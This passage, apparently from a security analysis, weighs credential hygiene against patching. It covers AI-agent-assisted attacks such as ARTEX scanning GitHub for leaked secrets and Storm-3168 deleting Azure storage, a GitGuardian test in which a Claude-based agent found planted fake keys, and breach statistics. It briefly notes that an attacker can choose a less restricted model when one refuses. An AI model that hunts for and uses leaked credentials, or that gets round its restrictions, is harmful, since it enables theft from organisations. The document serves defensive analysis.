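The coverage doesn't include how many of the affected tenants had stopped using Cloud Backup. Semon's remark about tenants without the application hints at what removal can achieve, because the stolen credential gave the attackers nothing there. If the attackers took their target list from ConnectWise's records, some of those tenants may have belonged to former customers who had removed the application, or equally to companies that never installed it.

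Most customers that installed a backup service presumably still wanted backups, so a search for stale grants would not have flagged the application. Narrowing its permissions would have helped a little. Customers could in principle have let it write only during a restore, making files harder to tamper with. But Storm-0940 steals data, which takes only the read access that every backup requires.

Giving up backups to avoid this risk would usually be a bad trade. Suppose Cloud Backup saves Larkfield $8,000 a year in expected losses from ransomware and accidents, while the risk of a stolen supplier credential adds $500. Larkfield should keep the service and watch it closely.

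### Costs for customers who did nothing wrong

The suspension left more than 2,300 of ConnectWise's partners without the service for up to 11 days. (This count of IT providers is unrelated to the 2,250 tenants that the attackers tried.) Existing backups were safe, but customers couldn't make new ones through Cloud Backup, so a ransomware attack in those days would have destroyed more of their recent work.

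Providers then had to reconnect every customer. In Burke (2026), *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*, Raissipour said that providers had to do this themselves and estimated that it would take five to ten minutes per tenant. At that rate, a provider with 100 customers would need between 8 and 17 hours.

Checking for intruders also took time, even where there were none. Progressive Computing had used SkyKick on only a couple of projects, but its staff spent several hours making sure neither the firm nor its customers had been hit. ConnectWise ran training sessions every two hours, day and night, to show partners what to look for. It couldn't check for them because it can't see into their customers' tenants.

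Where the attackers did get in, replacing ConnectWise's credential was not enough, because any secret they had added to another application would still work. The secrets from the five-minute episode were valid until 2028. One was for a tool that an IT provider uses to manage its customers, so the attackers could have used it to reach companies that had never used Cloud Backup. Dustin Bolander, who runs an IT provider and a company that makes a platform for managing Microsoft 365, told Burke that some customers have been breached and don't know it yet. He gave no figures, but customers that haven't checked for added secrets can't rule out a breach.

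Costs like these predate AI agents. In 2021, according to The Record, criminals attacked 60 direct customers of Kaseya, another supplier of IT management software, and through them hit around 1,500 businesses, or about 25 for each direct customer.

The Gordon-Loeb model explains why a supplier might accept too much of this risk. Suppose better protection for a credential would cost a supplier $100,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 1%. If a theft would cost the supplier $1 million, the protection would save it $50,000 a year on average, so the supplier wouldn't buy it. But if the theft would also cost each of 2,000 customers $5,000, the protection would save the customers a total of $500,000 a year on average.

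Each customer's share of that saving is $250, so all of them would gain if each paid $50 extra to fund the protection. Larkfield can't arrange this alone, because it has no good way to check how a supplier stores its keys, and a supplier that charges $50 more for security customers can't see may lose them to a cheaper competitor.

Faster attackers make the problem worse. In this example, customers lose $100,000 if a thief has time to exploit only 20 tenants before the supplier notices, but $10 million if agents can exploit all 2,000 in the same time. The supplier's own loss may rise much less. A contract that made the supplier pay for its customers' losses would give it a reason to spend the $100,000, but only up to the amount that it or its insurer could pay.

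## Application secrets left in public code and cloud accounts

Companies can leak and replace their own application secrets, which ConnectWise's customers could not do with the credential that opened their tenants. In autumn 2026, Microsoft published two reports on attackers who used such secrets. One attacker deleted much of an organisation's cloud storage. Others searched public code for secrets and then signed in as the applications those secrets belonged to.

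### Eighteen hours in one Azure tenant

In early June 2026, an attacker spent about 18 hours in a customer's tenant on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) links the attack to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 and others call JADEPUFFER.

The attacker controlled two service principals in the tenant and used them for different jobs, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). The attacker used the first to look around, making more than 300 requests over nearly 16 hours to list virtual machines and other resources. About 90 minutes after those requests began, the second took five seconds to list machines and resource groups in two subscriptions (the units Azure uses to manage and bill a customer's resources).

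After about 16 hours, the attacker used the second service principal to list where the organisation's web applications keep their settings, probably to look for credentials. Soon afterwards, it made more than 150 requests in 35 minutes to delete resources or collect credentials. The deletions took about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded. The attacker also tried to delete several databases, but every attempt failed because the requests used a version of Azure's API that doesn't support that kind of database.

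### Signs of an agent

The best evidence that an agent was involved comes from an earlier attack. Sysdig, a cloud security company, had described JADEPUFFER as running the first ransomware operation that a language model helped carry out from start to finish. The agent broke in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It collected credentials, moved to other systems, encrypted configuration files, deleted the original database tables and left a note demanding Bitcoin. Sysdig observed the agent "narrating its own intent the entire way", which an ordinary script wouldn't do.

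The timings of the Azure attack are much weaker evidence. The first service principal made a request about every three minutes, slow enough for a person at a keyboard. The deletions came about four seconds apart, too fast for most people but easy for a script. A script could also have listed two subscriptions in five seconds.

The failed database deletions are, if anything, slight evidence that a capable agent wasn't responsible, since one would normally read the error message, look up the right version and try again. The agent may have run a script it wrote earlier without checking the results, or a person may have written the script. Microsoft calls the attack "agentic-driven" and may well be right, but these timings wouldn't establish that without the link to JADEPUFFER.

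### The right to delete

The attacker could delete the storage accounts because the second service principal had permission to delete them. That principal could also act in more than one subscription, so a single stolen identity put a large part of the organisation's cloud at risk.

It is unclear how the attacker got control of the two identities, and neither is known to have been orphaned. An identity with such broad rights could be left over from an old migration, in which case someone should have removed it. It could equally belong to a tool that the company's engineers used every day to set up and take down servers. In that case the company couldn't have removed it, but could have split the tool's work between several identities, so that the one for routine jobs couldn't delete storage.

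LaPorte (2026), in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem*, argues that narrow permissions limit what a compromised identity can reach, but that companies also need safeguards independent of that identity. Azure locks block the deletion of a resource until somebody removes them. Storm-3168 targeted locks too, and a lock is of little use if the compromised identity can remove it. The company could give the right to remove locks to a separate account, or require a second person to approve their removal.

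Seven minutes is very little time to respond. If an alert had gone off at the first deletion and someone had disabled the service principal two minutes later, roughly 70% of the deletion attempts would have been prevented. But few companies can respond that quickly around the clock. The previous 16 hours were a better opportunity to respond, at least for identities whose activity is predictable. Larkfield's invoice program opens the same folder every night, so Larkfield could reasonably treat a request from it to list virtual machines as an emergency. The same request from an engineer's deployment tool wouldn't stand out, because the tool lists machines all the time.

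Microsoft (2026) described a case in May in which narrower permissions blocked one step of an attack but did not end it. A group it calls Storm-2949 tried to add its own credentials to a compromised service principal, to keep access after losing the user accounts it had taken over. The attempt failed for lack of permissions, but the group kept looking for other applications it could use, and took over three more user accounts by deceiving people and abusing password resets.

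### From a GitHub search to a key vault

Storm-3168 already had its service principals when Microsoft's timeline began. The 5 November report describes an earlier step, in which Microsoft saw attackers using ARTEX, the agent framework from the ConnectWise case, to search public code on GitHub for OAuth application secrets.

In one case, the agent found a secret and signed in as a service principal. Five minutes after starting its search, it was copying data out of Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports this timing. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article and one of its employees wrote it, but the timings come from Microsoft's report.

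A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later the agent was using the right one. Storm-3168's database deletions had failed for a similar reason and were never corrected. The quick correction in the vault is evidence of an agent, which the Vercel case lacked. It also saved the attacker the work of reading the error, finding the cause and changing the request.

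The five minutes began when the agent started searching, not when the secret leaked. The secret might have been public for an hour or for three years, and the company could have revoked it at any point in that time. Once the agent started looking, five minutes was probably too short for anyone to react.

### Thirty-three working secrets out of 45

Starting on 28 October, Microsoft saw sign-ins to organisations from a single internet address, using stolen application credentials that were still valid. The attackers took credentials and data from one organisation's key vaults and storage accounts and misused its Azure AI services, according to *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026).

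The closest thing to a victim count comes from Todyl, a security company that had traced a campaign from the same address. Jones (2026), in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*, reports that the attacker tried 45 application registrations at about 18 organisations and signed in with at least 33 of them. Those sign-ins gave access to 27 organisations, because some of the applications belonged to managed service providers and could reach the providers' clients. The attacker ran searches in 25 tenants, downloaded 81 files and accessed about 2,300 mailbox items. The attempts were still going on when Todyl published its findings.

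These figures may not cover everything in Microsoft's report, because the two campaigns overlap but may not be identical. Todyl's evidence of AI use is also weaker. Scripts made about 95% of the sign-ins, in bursts of up to 24 within ten seconds, and failed attempts repeated at fixed 11-second intervals. An AI agent can start such a script, but the fixed intervals don't suggest that an agent was analyzing each failure.

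Todyl believes that one operator was working through a stockpile of secrets assembled before 1 November. If so, many of the secrets had been in the stockpile for days or longer before the operator tried them. The campaign was fast once it began, but some owners would have had time to revoke their secrets if they had known about the leak.

The attacker succeeded with at least 73% of the registrations, compared with about 30% of the tenants in Huntress's data on the ConnectWise attack. The operator may have removed dead secrets beforehand, which would inflate the rate. If a thief does have a set of secrets this good, the break-even return per success is under $3 at $2 an attempt and about $136 at $100 an attempt. Even $136 is not much for access to a company's mail. Such a thief could have made money without agents, so the companies should have revoked those secrets long before ARTEX became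 known.

### Nine planted secrets

GitGuardian tested how well an agent finds secrets by giving ARTEX, running on one of Anthropic's Claude models, an imitation GitHub repository with nine fake credentials in it. The agent had no dedicated secret scanner. GitGuardian did 15 runs across five versions of the task. In some versions it told the agent to look for secrets, and in others it only asked the agent to assess the repository's security.

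*ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an AI agent started searching for secrets in nine of 15 runs, and each time it found eight of the nine secrets. Its first searches came after 6 to 13 seconds. Even a general request to assess security led it to read configuration files and the record of earlier changes.

One of the secrets the agent found was an Amazon cloud key that the researchers had deleted from the code right after publishing it. The key was still in the history because Git, the system underneath GitHub, keeps old versions of every file. The only secret the agent missed was in a saved change that no longer belonged to any branch of the project. Deleting a leaked key from the code does very little, because the key still works until someone revokes or rotates it.

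This test used one small, artificial repository, and ordinary scanners can read old versions too. The agent's advantage is that it needed no scanner and, in some runs, no instruction to look for secrets. GitGuardian has catalogued roughly 45 agent frameworks for attacks, counting variants, and Help Net Security reports that only four connect a secret scanner to the agent. The others may be almost as good at finding secrets without one.

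The test did not cover how an agent would use what it found, because the Claude model's restrictions prevented that. An attacker can choose a less restricted model. Agents' reports of their own success also need checking. When Amazon investigated campaigns that stole keys to AI services, it couldn't confirm everything the agents had written in their logs.

### Where the 29 million comes from

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that GitGuardian detected 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code) in 2025, which it rounds up to 29 million. The count was 34% higher than in 2024, and up from about 11 million in 2021.

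The number of public commits also rose by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of leaked secrets, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitGuardian (2026) warns in its press release that leaked secrets are growing faster than the software ecosystem, but it measures the ecosystem by the number of active developers, which secrets have outgrown by a factor of about 1.6 since 2021. The two findings are consistent because each developer now makes more commits, partly thanks to AI. Attackers care about the total number of leaked secrets, which still rose.

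A detected secret may not work. GitGuardian's yearly counts of detected secrets from 2021 to 2025 add up to about 93 million. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports just over half a million credentials in public repositories that still worked. That is roughly one for every 190 secrets GitGuardian counted, though the two counts probably differ in the places searched and the kinds of secret that could be tested.

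Around 200,000 of the half a million working keys appeared after GitHub turned on push protection by default. This feature blocks code containing a recognisable secret before it becomes public. It surely prevents some leaks, but many evidently still happen.

Some working keys are much more valuable than others. GitGuardian also found 474 leaked keys for GitHub Apps, which are programs that companies connect to their code repositories. All 474 still worked, and some gave administrator access (Mascellino, 2026, *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*). A company that has leaked one of these keys should deal with it before cleaning up expired test passwords.

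### Secrets from 2022 that still work

GitGuardian retests old leaked secrets to see whether anyone has disabled them. Of those it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

The usual way to test a secret is to try it on the service it belongs to. This works for a cloud key or a GitHub token, but not for the password to a database inside a company's private network, or for a password with no sign of what it opens. The 64% therefore covers only secrets that an outsider could test, which are also the ones an outside attacker can use most easily.

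A heading in the same GitGuardian report overstates the finding by applying the 64% to all secrets leaked in 2022. In the text below it, the figure covers only those that worked that year. If only half of the secrets leaked in 2022 worked when GitGuardian found them, 32% of all that year's leaked secrets would still work.

The slow decline between the two tests is more worrying than the 64%. At most about 9% of the secrets that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the next year. If these secrets leaked in mid-2022 on average, about 13% a year stopped working before January 2025. Owners who act on a leak probably do so early, so the remaining secrets increasingly belong to people who don't know about the leak or don't care. At 9% a year, it would take more than seven years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

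The retests can't separate orphaned secrets from neglected ones, because a key from an abandoned student project and a key that runs a company's payroll both count as valid. The student can easily revoke the first key if they remember it. The payroll key may still work because someone noticed the leak but feared that revoking the key would stop the payroll.

### New leaks and old piles

An attacker can monitor GitHub continuously and collect each new secret as it appears, or search it once for secrets that have accumulated. Regular rotation is much more effective against the single search, because many of the older secrets it finds will no longer work.

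Suppose 100 working secrets leak from an industry each year, and each keeps working for four years on average. About 400 would then be usable on any given day. If the owners rotated their secrets every 90 days, a leaked one would work for 45 days on average, and an attacker who searched once would find only about 12 usable secrets. But an attacker who watched constantly and acted within minutes would still get nearly all of the 100 that leak each year.

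Replacing secrets every 90 days helps much more against an attacker who arrives long after the leak than against a thief who needs only a day, where the earlier rotation formula showed almost no benefit. On that schedule, a secret from 2022 that still works in 2026 would have been replaced about 14 times. A stockpile becomes less useful as its secrets expire, so Todyl's operator would have had fewer working secrets to try, though how many fewer depends on the stockpile's age. As before, this assumes that the new secret stays secret.

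So a company with a large backlog has reason to rotate old secrets even if it can't do so quickly. It still needs to detect new leaks and replace the exposed secrets quickly, as in the example of Larkfield's invoice key.

### What decoy keys can show

GitGuardian's article for Help Net Security argues that leaked credentials are an old problem, but that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. The five-minute case can't confirm this, because nobody has published when the secret leaked. Researchers can measure the time with decoys, by leaking a fake key on purpose and recording when someone first tries it. No one has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so any attempt is suspicious.

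Dragos, an industrial security company, ran an experiment from July to November 2026 in which it sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and decoy credentials. Outsiders visited some of the addresses and used some of the decoy Amazon cloud keys, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos found evidence that attackers had broken into some providers. It also found that companies in marketplaces that pass prompts on to AI models had looked at customers' prompts without permission.

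For a company like Larkfield, the experiment means that a key pasted into a chatbot may have leaked even if it was never on GitHub. It doesn't show whether agents have shortened the delay, because a key in a prompt reaches a thief only through a careless or compromised company, whereas anyone can read a key on GitHub as soon as it appears. To test that, researchers would need to plant the same kind of key in the same kind of public repository and compare the delay with results from before attackers had agents.

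Attackers were probably abusing leaked secrets quickly before agents existed. Software could already find secrets in public code in 2021, when GitGuardian made 11 million detections, and a criminal could have run something similar. Testing whether a cloud key works takes one automated request. Neither step needs a language model, so the delay before first use could already have been very short for the kinds of key thieves most wanted.

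Working out what a leaked key could be used for was once the slow part. As with the secrets on the Recon server, a person would have explored the few keys that looked most valuable and ignored the rest. The owners of those ignored keys are the ones who should worry about agents.

Agents may mainly have changed what happens after a key is found. This fits Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), which names six groups that used the framework to speed up work they were already doing. An experiment with decoy keys could test the idea directly by measuring how long it takes for someone to try each key, and how long after that they take their first sensible action, such as opening the one file in a fake storage account that appears to hold passwords. If the idea is right, the first delay should be about the same as it was years ago and the second much shorter.

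## What breach datasets say about stolen credentials

The attacks on Vercel and ConnectWise made the news partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often stolen credentials matter. Datasets covering many breaches are a better guide, and at first sight they weaken the case for moving money from patching to credential hygiene.

### How breaches begin

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company Verizon, counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. Verizon looked at how roughly 20,000 breaches began, leaving out employees' mistakes and misuse of their access. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse, which used to be the most common way in, accounted for 13%, down from 22%, and phishing for 16%.

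Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from Verizon's new category for pretexting, in which an attacker talks someone into helping, for example by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee. Pretexting was the first step in 6% of breaches. It often overlaps with credential abuse, which would have been the first step in 16% of breaches without the new category. On a like-for-like basis, credential abuse therefore fell by six percentage points rather than nine.

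A smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer breaches. Verizon examined many more breaches than in earlier years. If the total had grown by 70%, 13% of the new total would be about as many breaches as 22% of the old one.

Verizon also counts credential abuse at any point in a breach, and by that measure it ranks first, at 39%. Exploitation of software flaws occurs at some point in 32% of breaches and is the entry point in 31%, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of breaches. Attackers seem to use software flaws mostly to get in, but they use credentials both to get in and to move around afterwards. GTG-1002's agents followed this pattern in Anthropic's first worked example, entering through a flaw and then trying stolen certificates on internal systems.

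### One hundred breaches counted in two ways

Here are 100 invented breaches that match Verizon's percentages. Verizon doesn't publish a breakdown of the 39 breaches with credential abuse by how the attacker got in, so most of the last column is a guess.

| Way in | Breaches | Breaches where the attacker used stolen credentials at any stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31 | 12 |
| Phishing | 16 | 8 |
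| Stolen credentials | 13 | 13 |
| Pretexting | 6 | 3 |
| Anything else | 34 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 39 |

Suppose each breach costs the victim $100,000. A control that stops attackers from getting in with stolen credentials, such as a second factor on every login, would prevent at most 13 breaches and save up to $1.3 million.

A control that limits an attacker's spread, such as narrower permissions, can reduce losses in the other 26 breaches with stolen credentials, but it can't prevent them because the attacker is already inside. If half the loss in each breach comes after the attacker starts using stolen credentials, the control could save up to $1.3 million as well. If the share is three quarters, it could save up to $1.95 million. Verizon doesn't report how losses divide between stages, so Larkfield can't use the 39% to work out how much limiting spread is worth.

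Perfect patching would prevent 31 breaches and save $3.1 million. Those 31 include 12 of the 26 breaches counted for the spread control, so the two savings can't simply be added together. All of these figures are upper limits, because an attacker who can't get in one way may try another.

Deleting a stale account works at both stages, because neither an outsider nor an intruder can use it. But the deletion prevents a loss only if an attacker would otherwise have used that account.

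Scheduled rotation is a weaker way to limit spread. Google Cloud reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time an attacker spent inside before discovery was 14 days, up from 11. With rotation every 90 days, a given credential has only a 16% chance of changing during a 14-day intrusion. The median was 122 days for spying and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, so rotation would usually interrupt those intruders if they relied on the old credential.

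Intruders can spread widely at some companies. One of Verizon's contributors mapped permissions at a group of organisations. In 16% of them, an intruder with an ordinary account had roughly an 80% chance or better of taking over an important administrator account or system.

Patching helps less at this stage. Verizon found that attackers exploited flaws to gain higher privileges in 9% of a subset of incidents. It also says that 83% of incidents did not involve this, although 9% would leave 91%. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security guidelines, repeats the 83% figure. Either figure suggests that most intruders gain privileges in other ways.

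### Whose breaches Verizon counts

The dataset covers more than 22,000 breaches at organisations in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied data. Verizon says they include its own investigators, police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers.

The full set has so many breaches that random error is at most 0.9 percentage points. Selection bias is a bigger problem, which Verizon discusses. A breach can enter the dataset only if someone notices it and a contributor hears about it. Ransomware victims learn of the attack from the ransom demand, and Verizon accepts that ransomware may be overrepresented. A thief who reads mail with a valid token may never be noticed, so the dataset could well understate that kind of theft.

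Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and spying campaigns this year. If a gang exploits one flaw at 500 companies, that can add 500 breaches to the exploitation count. The expanded collection may therefore account for some of the rise from 20% to 31%.

A single token-theft campaign can distort the figures in the other direction. The Drift thefts of August 2025 fall inside the period and potentially affected more than 700 organisations. If Verizon had counted 700 breaches from these thefts as starting with credential abuse, they would make up more than a quarter of that category. Verizon doesn't say how many it included or how it classified the way they began.

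The rates also vary widely around the averages. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), credential abuse was the first step in 5% to 25% of breaches, depending on the region. At small and medium-sized businesses, the closest match to Larkfield, 26% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with credential abuse.

The 13% means that about one in eight of the breaches Verizon could examine began with credential abuse. None of these percentages is the chance that a company will suffer a breach, a common mistake that risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against in an appendix to Verizon's report. Larkfield's own chance depends on its defences, and its history and security test results are better evidence of how good those defences are.

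The period includes GTG-1002 but ended before most of the agent-run attacks described so far. The FortiGate campaign came more than two months later, and the ConnectWise compromise almost a year later. If Verizon keeps to its usual calendar, its next edition will be the first to cover those attacks.

### Mandiant and IBM

Mandiant's figures agree with Verizon's about exploitation. SecurityWeek reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of cases, followed by voice phishing (11%), prior compromise (10%), stolen credentials (9%) and email phishing (6%). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that these shares cover only investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. If credential theft leaves fewer traces than an exploit, excluding the unsolved cases will understate the share of breaches that began with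 stolen credentials.

Exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years in a row, but Verizon has now ranked them first for the first time in 19 editions. Verizon's change is therefore weak evidence that attackers everywhere have suddenly changed their methods. The samples also differ. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that its figures come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, so the victims in its sample are probably those who could afford to hire Mandiant.

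Mandiant's 9% may also leave out some attacks that began with a stolen credential. If one group logs in with a stolen password and hands its access to another, someone investigating the second group's attack might record the way in as prior compromise. A help-desk worker who resets a password for an impostor gives away a credential, but that case could be recorded as voice phishing.

The ranking changes again for attacks on cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) ranks voice phishing first among these attacks, at 23%, and describes attackers harvesting long-lived OAuth tokens. These findings may be more relevant than the overall figures to a company like Larkfield, which keeps its mail and files in the cloud.

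IBM reports a much larger share for credentials. According to Security Boulevard's *IBM X-Force Report Surfaces Increased Exploitation of Public-Facing Apps* (2026), attackers exploited public-facing applications in 40% of incidents seen by X-Force, IBM's threat intelligence unit, and gained access to valid credentials in 32%. Computer Weekly describes the 32% as misuse of valid accounts. Obtaining a password and using it are different events, and a company that counts both will report a higher number than one that counts only the first step in each attack.

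IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) also draws on a different mix of evidence, which comes from incident response, penetration tests, the dark web and other intelligence. A penetration test can find a weakness that no criminal has ever used, so it matters which of IBM's figures include such tests.

| | What the shares cover | Exploited flaws or applications | Stolen or valid credentials |
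|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Confirmed breaches from many contributors, without employees' errors or misuse | 31% as the first step | 13% as the first step, 39% at any stage |
| Mandiant | Mandiant's own investigations with a known way in | 32% | 9% |
| IBM | Incidents seen by X-Force | 40% | 32% |

All three datasets show exploitation ahead of credentials as a way in. The size of the gap varies, and IBM's 32% is closer to Verizon's any-stage figure than to Verizon's 13%. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than that of three independent studies, because they cover much the same year and may share some victims of large campaigns.

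### What an "identity weakness" can include

A security company could report that 90% of incidents involved identity weaknesses without contradicting Verizon's 13%. Both figures could describe the same set of 100 hypothetical breaches.

Of the 100 cases, 13 began with stolen credentials and 39 involved them at some stage. If the company also counts every case in which an attacker deceived an employee, it adds the 11 phishing and pretexting cases without stolen credentials, for a total of 50. Suppose it also counts any victim that had an account with excessive permissions or no second factor. If 40 of the remaining 50 had such an account, the total is 90.

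The last step adds breaches in which the weakness may have made no difference. Verizon found that 37% of organisations in one dataset had a cloud administrator account without multi-factor login, and most of them had presumably not recently been breached. A researcher would have to compare victims with similar companies that escaped to learn whether such an account makes a breach more likely. If 90% of both groups had an identity weakness, the researcher could not tell from that figure what caused the breaches.

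The boundary between software flaws and identity weaknesses is also blurred. IBM's press release (2026) lists missing authentication controls among the main causes of a 44% rise in attacks that began with public-facing applications. When an attacker gets in through an application that requires no login, one analyst might record an exploited application and another an identity failure. Cleaning up old accounts wouldn't fix the missing login, however the attack is recorded.

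Insurers, by contrast, count claims for money. Verizon publishes a separate Breach Impact Study that uses real insurance claims. Claims are good evidence of what attacks cost, but a loss smaller than the policy's deductible may never lead to one. If someone spends a month reading Larkfield's mail and Larkfield never finds out, there will be no claim. Insurers also ask applicants about their defences, so insured companies may have more secure logins than others and suffer fewer thefts through weak ones.

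### A patching backlog

Verizon's patching figures are the strongest evidence that patching should come first. They cover flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as catalogued by the US government. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the ones they had in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of such flaws per organisation rose from 11 to 16.

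Organisations patched more but still fell further behind. In a dataset that counts each flaw on each system as a separate case, the total grew from about 296 million to 527 million. Organisations closed roughly 343 million cases within 28 days, up from 216 million, but the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% in 2024 to 35%.

Even with a large backlog, patching may not be the best use of the next $1,000. In every year that Verizon examined, organisations had fixed only 30% to 40% of cases after a week, despite three years of investment and government pressure. Verizon suggests there may be a practical limit at current resource levels. If so, spending a little more on the same process could prevent fewer losses than the 31% implies.

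Prioritizing which flaws to patch may help more than patching everything faster. Verizon's researchers found that, of the catalogued flaws with recent activity, attackers exploited nearly half almost every day. About 80% of those persistently exploited flaws were registered before 2024. Attackers don't need AI agents to exploit flaws that have been public for years and remain unpatched.

This looks a lot like stale credentials, where organisations also leave old weaknesses in place. Verizon found similar problems in the cloud systems of suppliers, who took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions, and about a month to fix half of their missing or faulty multi-factor logins. The permissions result comes from a small dataset of 354 cases, but it suggests that access problems can go unfixed even longer than software flaws.

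### AI's part in the 2025 figures

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the study, says that AI is "fundamentally reshaping" cybersecurity. The study makes more cautious claims about AI's effect by the end of 2025. CPO Magazine reports that the researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers' use of AI.

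Verizon worked with Anthropic to learn what attackers did with AI, using data about 793 malicious users of Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Most of these techniques were well known, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a rare one. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as high or critical risks.

Of the techniques for getting in, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches was 16%, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI help may not have made phishing more successful against organisations. Alternatively, AI may have made both phishing and other methods more productive, which would leave the shares unchanged while the number of breaches rose. The shares fit both explanations. Anthropic could also see only people who used its own models.

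IBM attributes more of the rise in exploitation to AI. Its press release lists AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and missing authentication as main drivers. But Mandiant concludes in its report, published by Google Cloud, that AI had not yet become the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

Models have improved so much since then that the 2025 figures can't rule out a large effect now, so they are more useful as a baseline. Exploitation's share should keep rising in the data for 2026 if agents mostly speed up exploits. If agents mostly speed up credential testing, credential abuse should regain some of its lost share, unless changes in what researchers collect hide the effect.

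### What stolen access sells for

Verizon also reports a price that can replace one of the invented numbers in the cost model. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to others. In the offers Verizon examined, access with an ordinary account typically cost around $700, and access with an administrator account about $1,300.

At $700, ordinary access is worth less than the earlier break-even value of $10,000 for attempts that cost $100 each, but more than the $200 for attempts that cost $2. With the same 1% chance of success, a broker would lose an average of $93 per attempt at the higher cost and make $5 at the lower one.

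The costs and the success rate are still invented, and an asking price isn't necessarily what a buyer pays. But the calculation shows that cheaper attempts could make ordinary accounts worth trying. A broker also avoids most of the work of turning access into money.

Another Verizon result looks like direct evidence that leaked credentials lead to ransomware. Verizon checked whether ransomware victims had earlier credential leaks, including thefts by infostealers. It found no leak within the year for 27% of victims. Half of the victims with a leak had one in the 95 days before the attack became public.

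That timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaks are common. The median small organisation in the dataset had seven a year. If seven leaks fell at random through the year, there would be an 88% chance of at least one in any given 95 days, whether or not an attack followed. Real leaks probably cluster, which would lower that figure. Even so, without a comparison group of companies that were not hit by ransomware, the result can't show how often attackers got in with a leaked credential.

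### Stale, orphaned or in daily use

Verizon's categories don't separate stale, orphaned and active credentials, and neither do the headline categories from Mandiant and IBM. A break-in using a password that an employee used that morning counts the same as one using an account nobody has touched since 2022. Verizon often doesn't know how attackers got the credentials they used in simple attacks on web applications, so investigators probably don't routinely record when anyone last needed those credentials.

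Verizon recommends disabling dormant accounts as a defence against several kinds of attack. The advice is sensible, but Verizon doesn't support it with a count of breaches that began with a dormant account.

The evidence is indirect and points in both directions. Verizon says that "a good number" of the widely reported supplier breaches in cloud systems resulted from missing multi-factor login, poor rotation, or users and service accounts with more access than they needed. That supports credential hygiene in the broad sense. But an account with too much access can still be needed for important work every night, like the one that runs Larkfield's invoice program.

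Attackers' methods inside networks suggest that active credentials matter a great deal. In 20% of the incidents in Verizon's detailed set, attackers copied credentials from the memory of a Windows computer, which made this one of the most common techniques. Those credentials generally belong to accounts that have logged in recently, so removing stale accounts would do little against the technique, although the technique could still expose an orphaned service account that runs every day.

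Without a count of breaches that involved stale credentials, we can't tell how much removing them would help. If 5% of the 39 invented breaches with stolen credentials involved a stale one, removing every stale credential would affect about two breaches in 100, compared with about 20 if the share were 50%. The case for hygiene is much stronger at 20, and these datasets don't rule out either number.

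Investigators could narrow the range by recording four things about each credential an attacker used: when it was last used legitimately, whether anyone still needed it, whether it had a known owner, and whether it gave more access than its purpose required. They could often find the last legitimate use in sign-in logs, but would need interviews for the rest, and people who have just had a breach may not want to admit that nobody owned the account.

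They would also need to know how common stale credentials are among those that attackers didn't use. Suppose 40% of a company's credentials are stale, but only 10% of its abused credentials are. A stale credential would then be a sixth as likely to be abused as an active one. It might still be the better one to remove, because nobody would miss it, but it would be wrong to claim that attackers particularly favour forgotten credentials.

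## Exotic AI threats and the advice defenders receive

The case for moving effort towards credential hygiene depends on whether defenders now spend some of that effort on exotic AI threats. The usual examples are AI-built exploits for unknown flaws, malware that rewrites itself, prompt injection and deepfakes. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. In May and November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported on attackers' use of AI, with much stronger evidence for some of these threats than for others.

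### A zero-day that needed a password

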